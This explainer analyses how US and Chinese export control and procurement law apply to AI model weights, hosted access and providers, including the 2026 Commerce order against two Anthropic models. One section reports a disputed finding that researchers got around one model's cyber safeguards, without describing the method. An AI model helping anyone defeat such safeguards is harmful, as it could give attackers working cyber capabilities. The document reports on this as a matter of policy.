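# How defense, export control and procurement law classifies providers of general-purpose AI models

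## What the law classifies: items, transactions and companies

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is a program that has been trained on broad data and can do many tasks, from drafting letters to finding faults in software. The companies that develop these models and offer them to others, called providers, sell to the public, to businesses abroad and to armed forces. Those sales can fall under laws that Congress and federal agencies wrote for other industries. Export control law governs what may leave the country or reach foreigners inside it, with a stricter set of rules for weapons. Procurement law governs how the government chooses and treats its suppliers.

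For years, these laws affected providers of general-purpose AI models mostly in theory. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American provider, to obtain a license before any foreign person could use two of its models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as unprecedented. The same year, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". The two actions had little in common legally, since the Commerce order covered foreign use of two products and the Pentagon's exclusion covered a vendor.

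### Weights, hosted access, outputs and open weights

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, a backgrounder from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the weights as essentially the knowledge of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the weights and the model's architecture (the code that fixes how the numbers combine) together make up the entire working model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, retrain it for malicious purposes or study it to build a rival. To a lawyer, weights look like software or a blueprint, which a person can ship or steal.

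Most paying customers use a model through hosted access and never receive its weights. They send a prompt over the internet, the model runs on servers that the provider controls, and an answer comes back. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) stresses how much control the provider keeps, since it can monitor, reconfigure, limit or revoke access after the sale. A government can therefore cut off a hosted model with a single letter to the provider, which it could not do with weights that someone else has already copied. But hosted access looks like a service, and the Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as outside export control.

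Export controls may apply to a model's outputs even when the model itself is not controlled. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law defines controlled technical information by its content, regardless of who or what produced it. On that reading, a schematic for a missile guidance system would have the same status in a chat window as in a leaked document.

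Dual-use export rules have long excluded published information and software, except for some encryption code. This exclusion covers model weights that providers publish for anyone to download, so a regulated file can become unregulated when its owner posts it online, though its capabilities have not changed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the one American rule written to control weights as such. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule also left out open-weight models, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The Trump administration dropped the rule before its main requirements took effect.

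### Why the provider is not the thing classified

The basic units of export law are the item (a commodity, a piece of software or a body of technology) and the transaction (sending the item abroad, passing it on there, or releasing it to a foreigner at home). A company acquires duties by carrying out a transaction, and the law has no "export-controlled" status for the seller itself. The dual-use rules, as quoted by Just Security, define the exporter as the person with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". A provider that trains a dangerous model does not export it by letting only Americans use it inside the country.

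*Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists wholly domestic activity with no foreign person involved as outside the reach of export controls. This is not quite true for weapons, because a company that manufactures a defense article in the United States must register with the State Department even if it never exports one. Registration is the closest export law comes to classifying a company, and it still depends on the item the company makes.

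An item also keeps its classification when it changes hands. The dual-use rules cover American-origin items wherever they are, so a German firm that lawfully receives a controlled file may need the US government's permission to pass it to a firm in Brazil, even if the original provider is no longer involved.

Procurement law starts with the supplier. The government decides whether a company is fit to sell to it and on what terms, and an adverse finding can affect products that are harmless in themselves. Licensing law applies to the operator of an activity. For example, private companies that run imaging satellites need a license under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, and breaking that law carries a civil penalty of up to $14,432 per violation, according to the Commerce Department's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. An operator's license can set conditions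 on routine domestic conduct, which is hard to regulate through an export license. The federal government has no equivalent license for AI models. The closest measure is a June 2026 executive order on voluntary security review before release.

### The three American regimes

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, as well as purely civilian goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Almost everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", but this means only that BIS has jurisdiction. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The controls apply to exports, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines broadly. An export includes sending an item out of the country in any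 manner, and also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. Object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is exempt from the deemed-export rule. This exemption matters for model weights because they don't closely resemble either source code or object code.

BIS's *Penalties* gives a maximum civil fine of $374,474 per violation of the EAR or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties run to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports a civil penalty at the maximum, $252.5 million or twice the value of the transactions, for semiconductor products that reached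 China through South Korea. Most settlements are much smaller. Civil liability is strict, so a provider could not escape it merely by showing that a user had tricked its model.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related information. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers them under the Arms Export Control Act. Their central term is "defense article", which means an item or technical data on the US Munitions List. Technical data includes information required to design, build, operate or repair a listed weapon, and software directly related to one. The State Department's *Purpose and Definitions*, part 120 of the ITAR, also covers "defense services", such as helping a foreign person to develop or use a defense article. Under part 120, the buyer's intended use, military or civilian, does not by itself determine whether an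 item falls under the ITAR, so office software does not become a defense article just because an army buys it.

The State Department alone regulates items on the Munitions List, and the EAR does not apply to them. A company that manufactures or exports a defense article even once must register under the department's *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters*. Registration costs a new registrant $3,000 a year. Registrants must also keep records for five years, open them to inspection and give 60 days' notice before selling control of the company to a foreign buyer. Firms that produce only unclassified technical data, or make articles solely for research, need not register, but they still need approval to export. The department's *Violations and Penalties* sets a maximum civil penalty, for most violations, of $1,271,078 or twice the transaction's value. The dollar figure dates from 2025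 and still applies because the Office of Management and Budget canceled the 2026 inflation adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains. The department can also debar a violator from the arms trade, generally for three years, and willful violations are crimes. In addition, the department may not license arms exports by a company that has lost its export privileges at BIS.

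Federal procurement law rests mainly on the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The White House procurement policy office, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA agree on its text, according to Congress.wiki's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2026-01; Introduction*. A provider has duties under the FAR only if it bids for or wins government work, directly or through another contractor. The FAR imposes these duties largely through standard clauses that make public policy part of the contract. A supplier that breaks them can lose the contract, and one that makes false claims for payment faces $14,308 to $28,619 per violation under the False Claims Act, plus three times the government's loss. Agencies can also exclude a supplier from future work, which may be the more serious penalty for a company with large public contracts.

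The US government is rewriting the FAR. Agencies have already adopted revised text through interim deviations, and formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, with proposals to revise 20 of the FAR's parts, according to *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Descriptions of particular clauses may therefore be out of date within months.

### Control by list and control by end use

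One of the two main ways export rules identify transactions that need a license is by listing items. The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical features and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item under the EAR that matches no entry is classed as EAR99, and most EAR99 items can be exported without a license. Software and technology are usually listed because of their connection to a listed product. According to SIPRI, the usual international tests are that software must be "specially designed or modified" for the product, and technology must be "required" for the product to reach the controlled performance. General-purpose models fit these tests badly because a model that can help with many tasks was not, on any ordinary reading, specially designed for one of them.

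Export control law also classifies transactions by what the recipient will do with the item. End-use controls, also called catch-all controls, require a license even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it will help to make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not finding out. BIS can also provide the knowledge by informing one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a stated transaction now needs a license. CSET counts controls on named end users, such as the Entity List of restricted foreign companies, as a separate type, though they also depend on the recipient.

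With a control list, a provider knows in advance whether its model is covered, but someone has to set the threshold that separates the worrying models from the rest and keep it current. End-use control requires no threshold but depends on facts about customers, and a provider has few of these when it hosts millions of users, some of whom lie about their location. SIPRI doubts that either method could cover all widely applicable models without seriously disrupting commerce, and nothing in the design of these rules suggests otherwise.

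### Five kinds of safety obligation

Laws that were not written for AI safety can still impose duties that serve it. Those duties fall into five kinds.

Securing weights means protecting the file from theft or unauthorized copying. This was one aim of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, BIS wanted the most advanced American weights stored abroad only under stringent security conditions.

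Testing before release means examining a model for dangerous abilities while the provider can still hold it back. The review process in the June 2026 order is an example. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the process, because it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

Export law by nature restricts users or uses, since a license is permission for a particular recipient and often a particular purpose.

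The proposed FAR text would standardize a 72-hour deadline for various security reports and require contractors to report incidents involving sensitive unclassified government information, according to Ward & Berry's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress*. The State Department strongly encourages companies to disclose their own ITAR violations and counts a failure to do so against them. Neither measure is aimed at cases where a model behaves dangerously without breaking an export rule or exposing government data.

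Export law can work against disclosing a model's risks to outsiders (customers, researchers or the public). The Arms Export Control Act keeps most information from license applications confidential unless the Secretary of State finds that releasing it is in the national interest, and "is informed" letters go confidentially to their recipients. The June letter to Anthropic became public because Bloomberg published it.

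### One company in several categories

Suppose a provider in Seattle keeps its model's weights on its own servers and sells hosted access in forty countries. It also tunes a version of the model for an allied state's defense ministry.

The base weights are an item in the United States, so they are subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99. Keeping them there requires no license. The foreign customers receive the model's answers but never its weights. For years that would have been enough to conclude that there was no export, but since June 2026 the provider has had to consider that Commerce may treat their access as one. If one of those customers is designing a missile, the end-use rules can apply even though the model is not on any control list.

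The classification of the tuned version depends on the data used to tune it. If the provider tuned the model to summarize the ministry's correspondence, it stays under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, even if its users are military. The provider might instead have trained it on performance data from an American radar on the Munitions List. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that such a dataset may itself be technical data. If so, the provider would need the State Department's approval before sharing the data with the ministry, and again before teaching the ministry's staff to operate the radar with the model's help. It is less clear whether the tuned weights are also a defense article. Under the ITAR, a defense article stays controlled after someone builds it into a larger product, but the regulations contain no test for when training counts as building data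 into weights.

If the Pentagon also buys the base model, the provider becomes a government supplier. Its contract then includes FAR clauses, and the government could exclude it if the relationship deteriorates. This part of the example is fairly ordinary, since the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google contracts of up to $200 million each.

An Indian engineer on the staff might work on the base model without a license but need the State Department's permission to open the radar data in the same building.

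## Putting model weights on an export control list

Model weights had their own entry on the Commerce Control List from January 2025 to November 2026, but BIS never enforced it. Now that the entry is gone, the weights of a general-purpose model are most likely classified as EAR99 again. China proposed a comparable control in October 2026.

### How an item gets a classification

An ECCN has five characters. The first is a digit for one of ten categories (4 is computers), and the second is a letter for the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology. The last three digits identify the entry, which lists technical features, reasons for control and any license exceptions. An exporter looks for an entry that matches its product, then checks the reasons for control against a chart of countries to see whether the shipment needs a license. Exporters usually do this themselves,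 though they can ask BIS for a formal classification.

An item that matches no entry falls into the residual class, EAR99, even if BIS has never examined it or found it harmless. It still needs a license if it is going to an embargoed country, to many of the parties on restricted lists, or for a prohibited end use. A provider could copy EAR99 weights to a data center in Brazil without a license but would need one to copy them to a data center in Iran.

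BIS adds an entry by publishing a rule, normally after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. Many entries copy lists the United States has negotiated with other countries, and those negotiations can take years. BIS can also add an entry without other countries' agreement, and ECRA exempts it from the usual requirement to propose a rule and take comments first.

BIS has had a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, since 2012 for items that need control before anyone has agreed on a permanent entry. The Y stands for the letter of the item type, so software is listed as 0D521 and technology as 0E521. To list an item, Commerce must find, with the agreement of Defense and State, that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify control. The item then needs a license for every country except Canada. After a year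 it returns to EAR99 unless BIS has moved it to a permanent entry or extended the listing. Extensions normally require that the United States has proposed the control to its international partners.

BIS used the 0Y521 category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images and similar data. The entry covered only software that had a graphical interface for marking examples of an object and also performed several other listed steps. No general-purpose model would have met that description, but BIS could write a 0Y521 entry for one if the departments agreed.

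Section 1758 of ECRA provides another quick route. It requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials have to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American research and whether it would work. Commerce can then impose interim controls. The statute's own example is informing a person that an export needs a license, so a single letter can be enough, as it was for Anthropic in June 2026. The route is quick only once the technology has been identified, a process that is supposed to include public comment. BIS named AI as a candidate in a November 2018 notice but took more than six years to list any general-purpose model's weights.

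### Which weights ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations, meaning any values learned in training. It didn't cover a model's architecture or supporting code. BIS reasoned that these are often public, or at least easier to reverse-engineer than the weights are to retrain.

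The letter E in the classification number put weights under technology, which avoided the question of whether they are more like source code or object code. It also meant that letting a foreign employee see the weights could be a deemed export. BIS waived the license requirement for people employed by companies with headquarters in the United States or in 18 allied places. A Chinese citizen employed by an American provider could therefore have worked with controlled weights in California without a license.

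Note 1 to the entry excluded open weights under the EAR's general exemption for "published" items. BIS justified applying the exemption to AI by citing the safety researchers and small companies that depend on open weights, and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". The note also exempted people who trained published weights further and kept the result private, as long as the added training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a figure taken from Note 2, whichever was higher.

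Note 2 also excluded some closed models. The threshold was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, as measured by a set of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was outside the entry, even if it had used more than 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody needs to steal a closed model if a better one is available to download. Exporters could apply the test themselves or rely on an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. The published model could come from any country, so a Chinese company that posted a strong enough model online would have freed some American companies from needing a license.

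The license requirement applied worldwide, but BIS meant to treat applications very differently depending on the country:

| Recipient | Treatment of controlled weights |
|---|---|
| Located in one of 18 allied places, such as Japan, Germany or Taiwan | License exception available if security conditions met; otherwise presumption of approval |
| Located elsewhere, with an ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 | License exception available if security conditions met, except in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo |
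| Located elsewhere, with a parent elsewhere | Presumption of denial |

An American provider could thus have stored its weights in its own data center in Singapore, while a Singaporean firm applying to receive them would have expected a refusal. BIS said it was this strict because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do, and because copying weights takes only basic computer equipment.

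An exporter could use the license exception only after making sure that the recipient had specific security measures in place, which BIS took from its standards for approved foreign data centers. BIS postponed compliance with those measures to January 15, 2026, eight months after the compliance date for the rest of the rule. The rule would not have required these measures for weights that stayed in the United States.

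Weights trained abroad could also fall under the entry. BIS claimed jurisdiction over any foreign model above the threshold if the data center that produced it ran on certain chips or servers covered by American controls. A French provider that trained such a model in France on those chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other hardware would not have removed that requirement.

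BIS also warned cloud companies to ask American subsidiaries of firms based outside the favored countries whether they planned to export model weights. The warning applied when a subsidiary rented enough computing power in the United States to train a controlled model. A cloud company that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

### Working the threshold

Developers usually estimate the computation used in training as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, this gives:

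6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

These weights would have been on the list unless an open model of similar ability existed. If the provider had stopped training at 33 trillion tokens, the total compute would have been 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the weights would have been classified as EAR99, though few users could have told the two models apart.

The smaller model could easily lose its EAR99 classification, because later training counts toward the total. Fine-tuning that takes another 2 × 10^24 operations, about 2 percent of the original run, would bring the total above 10^26. The allowance in Note 1 wouldn't apply, since it covers only published weights. A customer in Germany could lawfully receive the weights as EAR99 and turn them into a controlled item by training them on its own documents.

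The threshold is a worse fit for distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the provider uses the 500-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold. Generating the text takes about 10^25 more, at two operations per parameter per token. The definition of "operations" excludes the collection and curation of training data, and a lawyer could argue that this exclusion covers generating the text. Even if those operations count, the total is only about an eighth of the threshold. The small model would be weaker than the large one, but it could keep much of the large model's skill in one dangerous field and still be EAR99.

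The same ambiguity matters more in practice for reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Making the attempts can take more computation than learning from them. If the attempts count as training, a model can cross the threshold well before the usual estimate suggests.

A fine-tuned version of the 1.2 × 10^26 model would have stayed on the list whatever the purpose of the tuning, even if it was to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Whether a fine-tuned open model was listed would have depended on the best open model at the time. If matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the 25 percent allowance would be 5 × 10^25. A company could then add 4 × 10^25 operations to the published weights and export the result without a license, but it would need one if it added 6 × 10^25. In January 2025, the fixed allowance of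 2 × 10^25 applied instead, as BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the estimate should count only the parameters used. A model with 2 trillion parameters might use 50 billion per token. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is far below the threshold even though the model is four times the size of the one in the first example.

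Before BIS adopted the figure of 10^26, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used it for a reporting duty. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses it to define which developers have transparency duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A provider can acquire duties under those laws without sending its weights anywhere, whereas the threshold in 4E091 took effect only when someone exported the weights or released them to a foreigner.

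### From non-enforcement to rescission

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule and had told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, so a provider that sent controlled weights to a Singaporean firm without a license would still formally have broken the law.

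Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether this announcement was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to both houses before they take effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for striking them down. Commerce replied that it had only announced the start of a process. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026), GAO agreed about the planned rescission, because Commerce had not yet taken the necessary steps. But it concluded that the instruction to enforcement staff was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, because the instruction applied to every exporter and had no draft or comment period attached.

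GAO's decision concerned Commerce's obligations to Congress and did not restart enforcement. The entry remained in the regulations for another six months. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that no one had ever enforced it. The November rule's new controls cover chips, including Chinese companies' remote use of them, and do not replace the entry for weights.

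The control never operated, so arguments for and against it rest on its design rather than on a record of licenses granted, thefts prevented or sales lost.

### The arguments for and against listing weights

The best argument for the entry is that weights are the part of a model a rival or criminal can't easily replace. A foreign group might copy the architecture from published papers, but it would need thousands of advanced chips for months to produce comparable weights. Whoever has the weights can also remove the safeguards a provider builds into its hosted service. BIS added that foreign customers could still use a model online, since the rule put no new restrictions on doing so.

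A published entry is also fairer to providers than a confidential letter, because competitors face the same rule and outsiders can criticize it. The public could comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, though the government put it into effect without waiting for the comments.

One objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. BIS called it "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing evidence that performance improves with compute when the architecture stays the same, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. But architectures and training methods change, and a provider can move abilities across the threshold through distillation, as in the example above. Testing what a model can do in biology or hacking would address the government's concern more directly. Such tests would be harder to write into a control list, because the exporter would have to run them and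 the results could depend on how much effort the exporter put in.

It's also doubtful that many providers wanted to export closed weights, since BIS itself observed that developers hold them closely. Such weights are most likely to reach a hostile government through theft, which a license requirement doesn't prevent. The entry could reduce that risk only through its security conditions, which covered copies abroad. American companies were expected to keep many of their most valuable copies in the United States, where the rule imposed no requirements.

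Open models pose a larger difficulty, because providers could escape the control by publishing their weights, which is the most complete way of giving them to foreigners. BIS had a sensible answer for January 2025, when the best open models were behind the best closed ones. But that answer made the control temporary for any particular model, since an open model would eventually match it and Note 2 would then release the controlled model from the list. BIS still saw a benefit in delay, because it wanted time to study each generation of models and develop safety measures before the most advanced weights spread around the world.

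If the aim is to buy that time, listing closed weights makes some sense, mainly as a way to impose security standards on foreign data centers. It does much less to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

### China's draft of October 2026

In Announcement No. 48, published on October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

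For large models there are two kinds of test. One concerns training data. A model that provides services after training on China's "core data" would be on the prohibited list, and one trained on "important data" would be on the restricted list. These are categories from Chinese data security law, and a model's size is irrelevant to them. The other kind concerns scale and ability. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, reports that the core technology of a large model would be restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

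- training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its ability is at the world's leading level, defined as a place in the top ten.

The compute threshold is the same as the American one, but the alternative tests cover some models that it misses. The mixture-of-experts model from the earlier example would fall outside 4E091 but meet the parameter test, if the draft counts all parameters and not just those in use at one time. A distilled model could fall below both the compute and parameter thresholds and still qualify through its ranking. However, the ranking test would make a provider's legal position depend on its competitors. A model in tenth place in March could drop off the restricted list in April without any change to its weights.

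荣 applies the conditions to specific models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is under the limit, but it ranks in the top ten. 荣 presents only ERNIE 5.0 as a closed model that the new controls would cover. DeepSeek had already published its model's full weights, which exempts them from the controls, and the same exemption applies to the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

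That protection comes from an exemption for technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. According to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, a company that wants to open-source a restricted technology it has not yet published would need a license, but would get it automatically, more or less on filing. The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad. Under the American entry, by contrast, a provider could publish its weights without applying for anything.

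The proposals would leave hosted access unrestricted, including through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as well as lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology. Like the US government in the AI Diffusion Rule, Beijing is therefore mainly concerned with where the weights go.

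The draft also has tests for agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. 荣 lists several, such as breaking a task into a chain of at least 20 steps or choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates for each. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performing agents made mainly for the military, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. In an interview reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a ministry spokesperson explained the code-generation entry as a precaution against attacks on sensitive systems, including by non-state groups.

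These restrictions were only proposals, but a registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue is in force, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. 4E091 had no equivalent to the change-of-control trigger, since it concerned movements of weights rather than sales of companies.

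Companies must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the deal's value. The announcement's list of the main information required does not include how the recipient will protect the weights or whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22. The comment period closed on November 15. By early December the ministry had not published a final catalogue, so the new prohibitions and license requirements were not yet in force, though companies still had to register.

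### The Wassenaar and European lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agrees on a common list of dual-use items. Its list has no entry for model weights as such. Adding weights would require every member's agreement, and Russia's membership has made agreement on new controls very difficult since 2022.

The EU Dual-Use Regulation has no entry for weights either. Its list, Annex I, mostly reproduces what Wassenaar and similar groups have agreed. The European Commission's September 2025 update added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, but no AI models. The regulation does let a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, and other member states can then enforce that control at their own borders. France or the Netherlands could require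 a license for weights without waiting for Wassenaar or the rest of the Union.

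## Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The AI Diffusion Rule restricted copies of model weights but let foreign customers use the same models online. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, requiring Anthropic by letter to get a license before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days, before a court could rule on it. It is therefore still unsettled whether someone abroad who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export, though the existing rules suggest not.

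### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with added cybersecurity safeguards, and the company had held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities.

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that said, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" (News Times, 2026). According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic's own foreign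 employees counted as foreign persons. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people had access to the public model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the models, also lost access.

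BIS has sent "is informed" letters before, mostly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually require licenses for dealings with specific Chinese companies, and that BIS often follows them with a public restriction. A letter takes effect immediately, with no draft or comment period. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it named no customer and covered every foreigner.

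On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington and asked the court to vacate the order. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, but some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

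Lutnick relaxed the order three days later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, a French employee of Anthropic could therefore work on Mythos 5, the more capable model, without a license but needed one for Fable 5, the version with added safeguards.

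Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing BIS's view of "the diversion risks now presented". The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including proactive work to detect and address security problems. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from July 1. In a statement in MLex (2026), Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to American organizations and would coordinate with the government before giving it to more partners at home and abroad. Since a license was no longer required, this limit on Mythos 5 seems to have rested on the company's agreement with the government.

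Legion then dropped its suit, so the court never decided whether Commerce had the authority to issue the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that someone had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how dangerous the finding was and how Anthropic responded. Anthropic later said the report came from researchers at Amazon, which is one of its main investors and also supplies it with computing power.

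*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the company's account and the government's, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the finding could make a cyber weapon operable, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Lutnick's letter instead cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models.

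Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Before the release, the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. The company conceded that no provider can make a model perfectly resistant, and argued that recalling models over narrow failures would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 before its release.

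Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between asking how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools and asking only whether the model has a dangerous ability. This distinction helps explain why the two sides didn't address each other's arguments. Anthropic's evidence is relevant only to the first question, where it is strong. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because nobody can withdraw an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. But the same reasoning would cover other companies' models with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those.

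The head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

### The government's argument

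Commerce never had to defend its letter in court. To succeed, it would have needed something like the following argument:

1. The model is an item subject to the EAR.
2. Giving a user access to the model releases it to that user.
3. Releasing it to a foreign person is an export, even inside the United States.
4. ECRA and the EAR allow Commerce to require a license for all such exports, to any country.

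The first premise is easy to accept for weights. Weights on an American server are subject to the EAR, and § 744.22, which Lutnick cited, applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the Commerce Control List. Commerce therefore did not need to rely on the unenforced ECCN 4E091.

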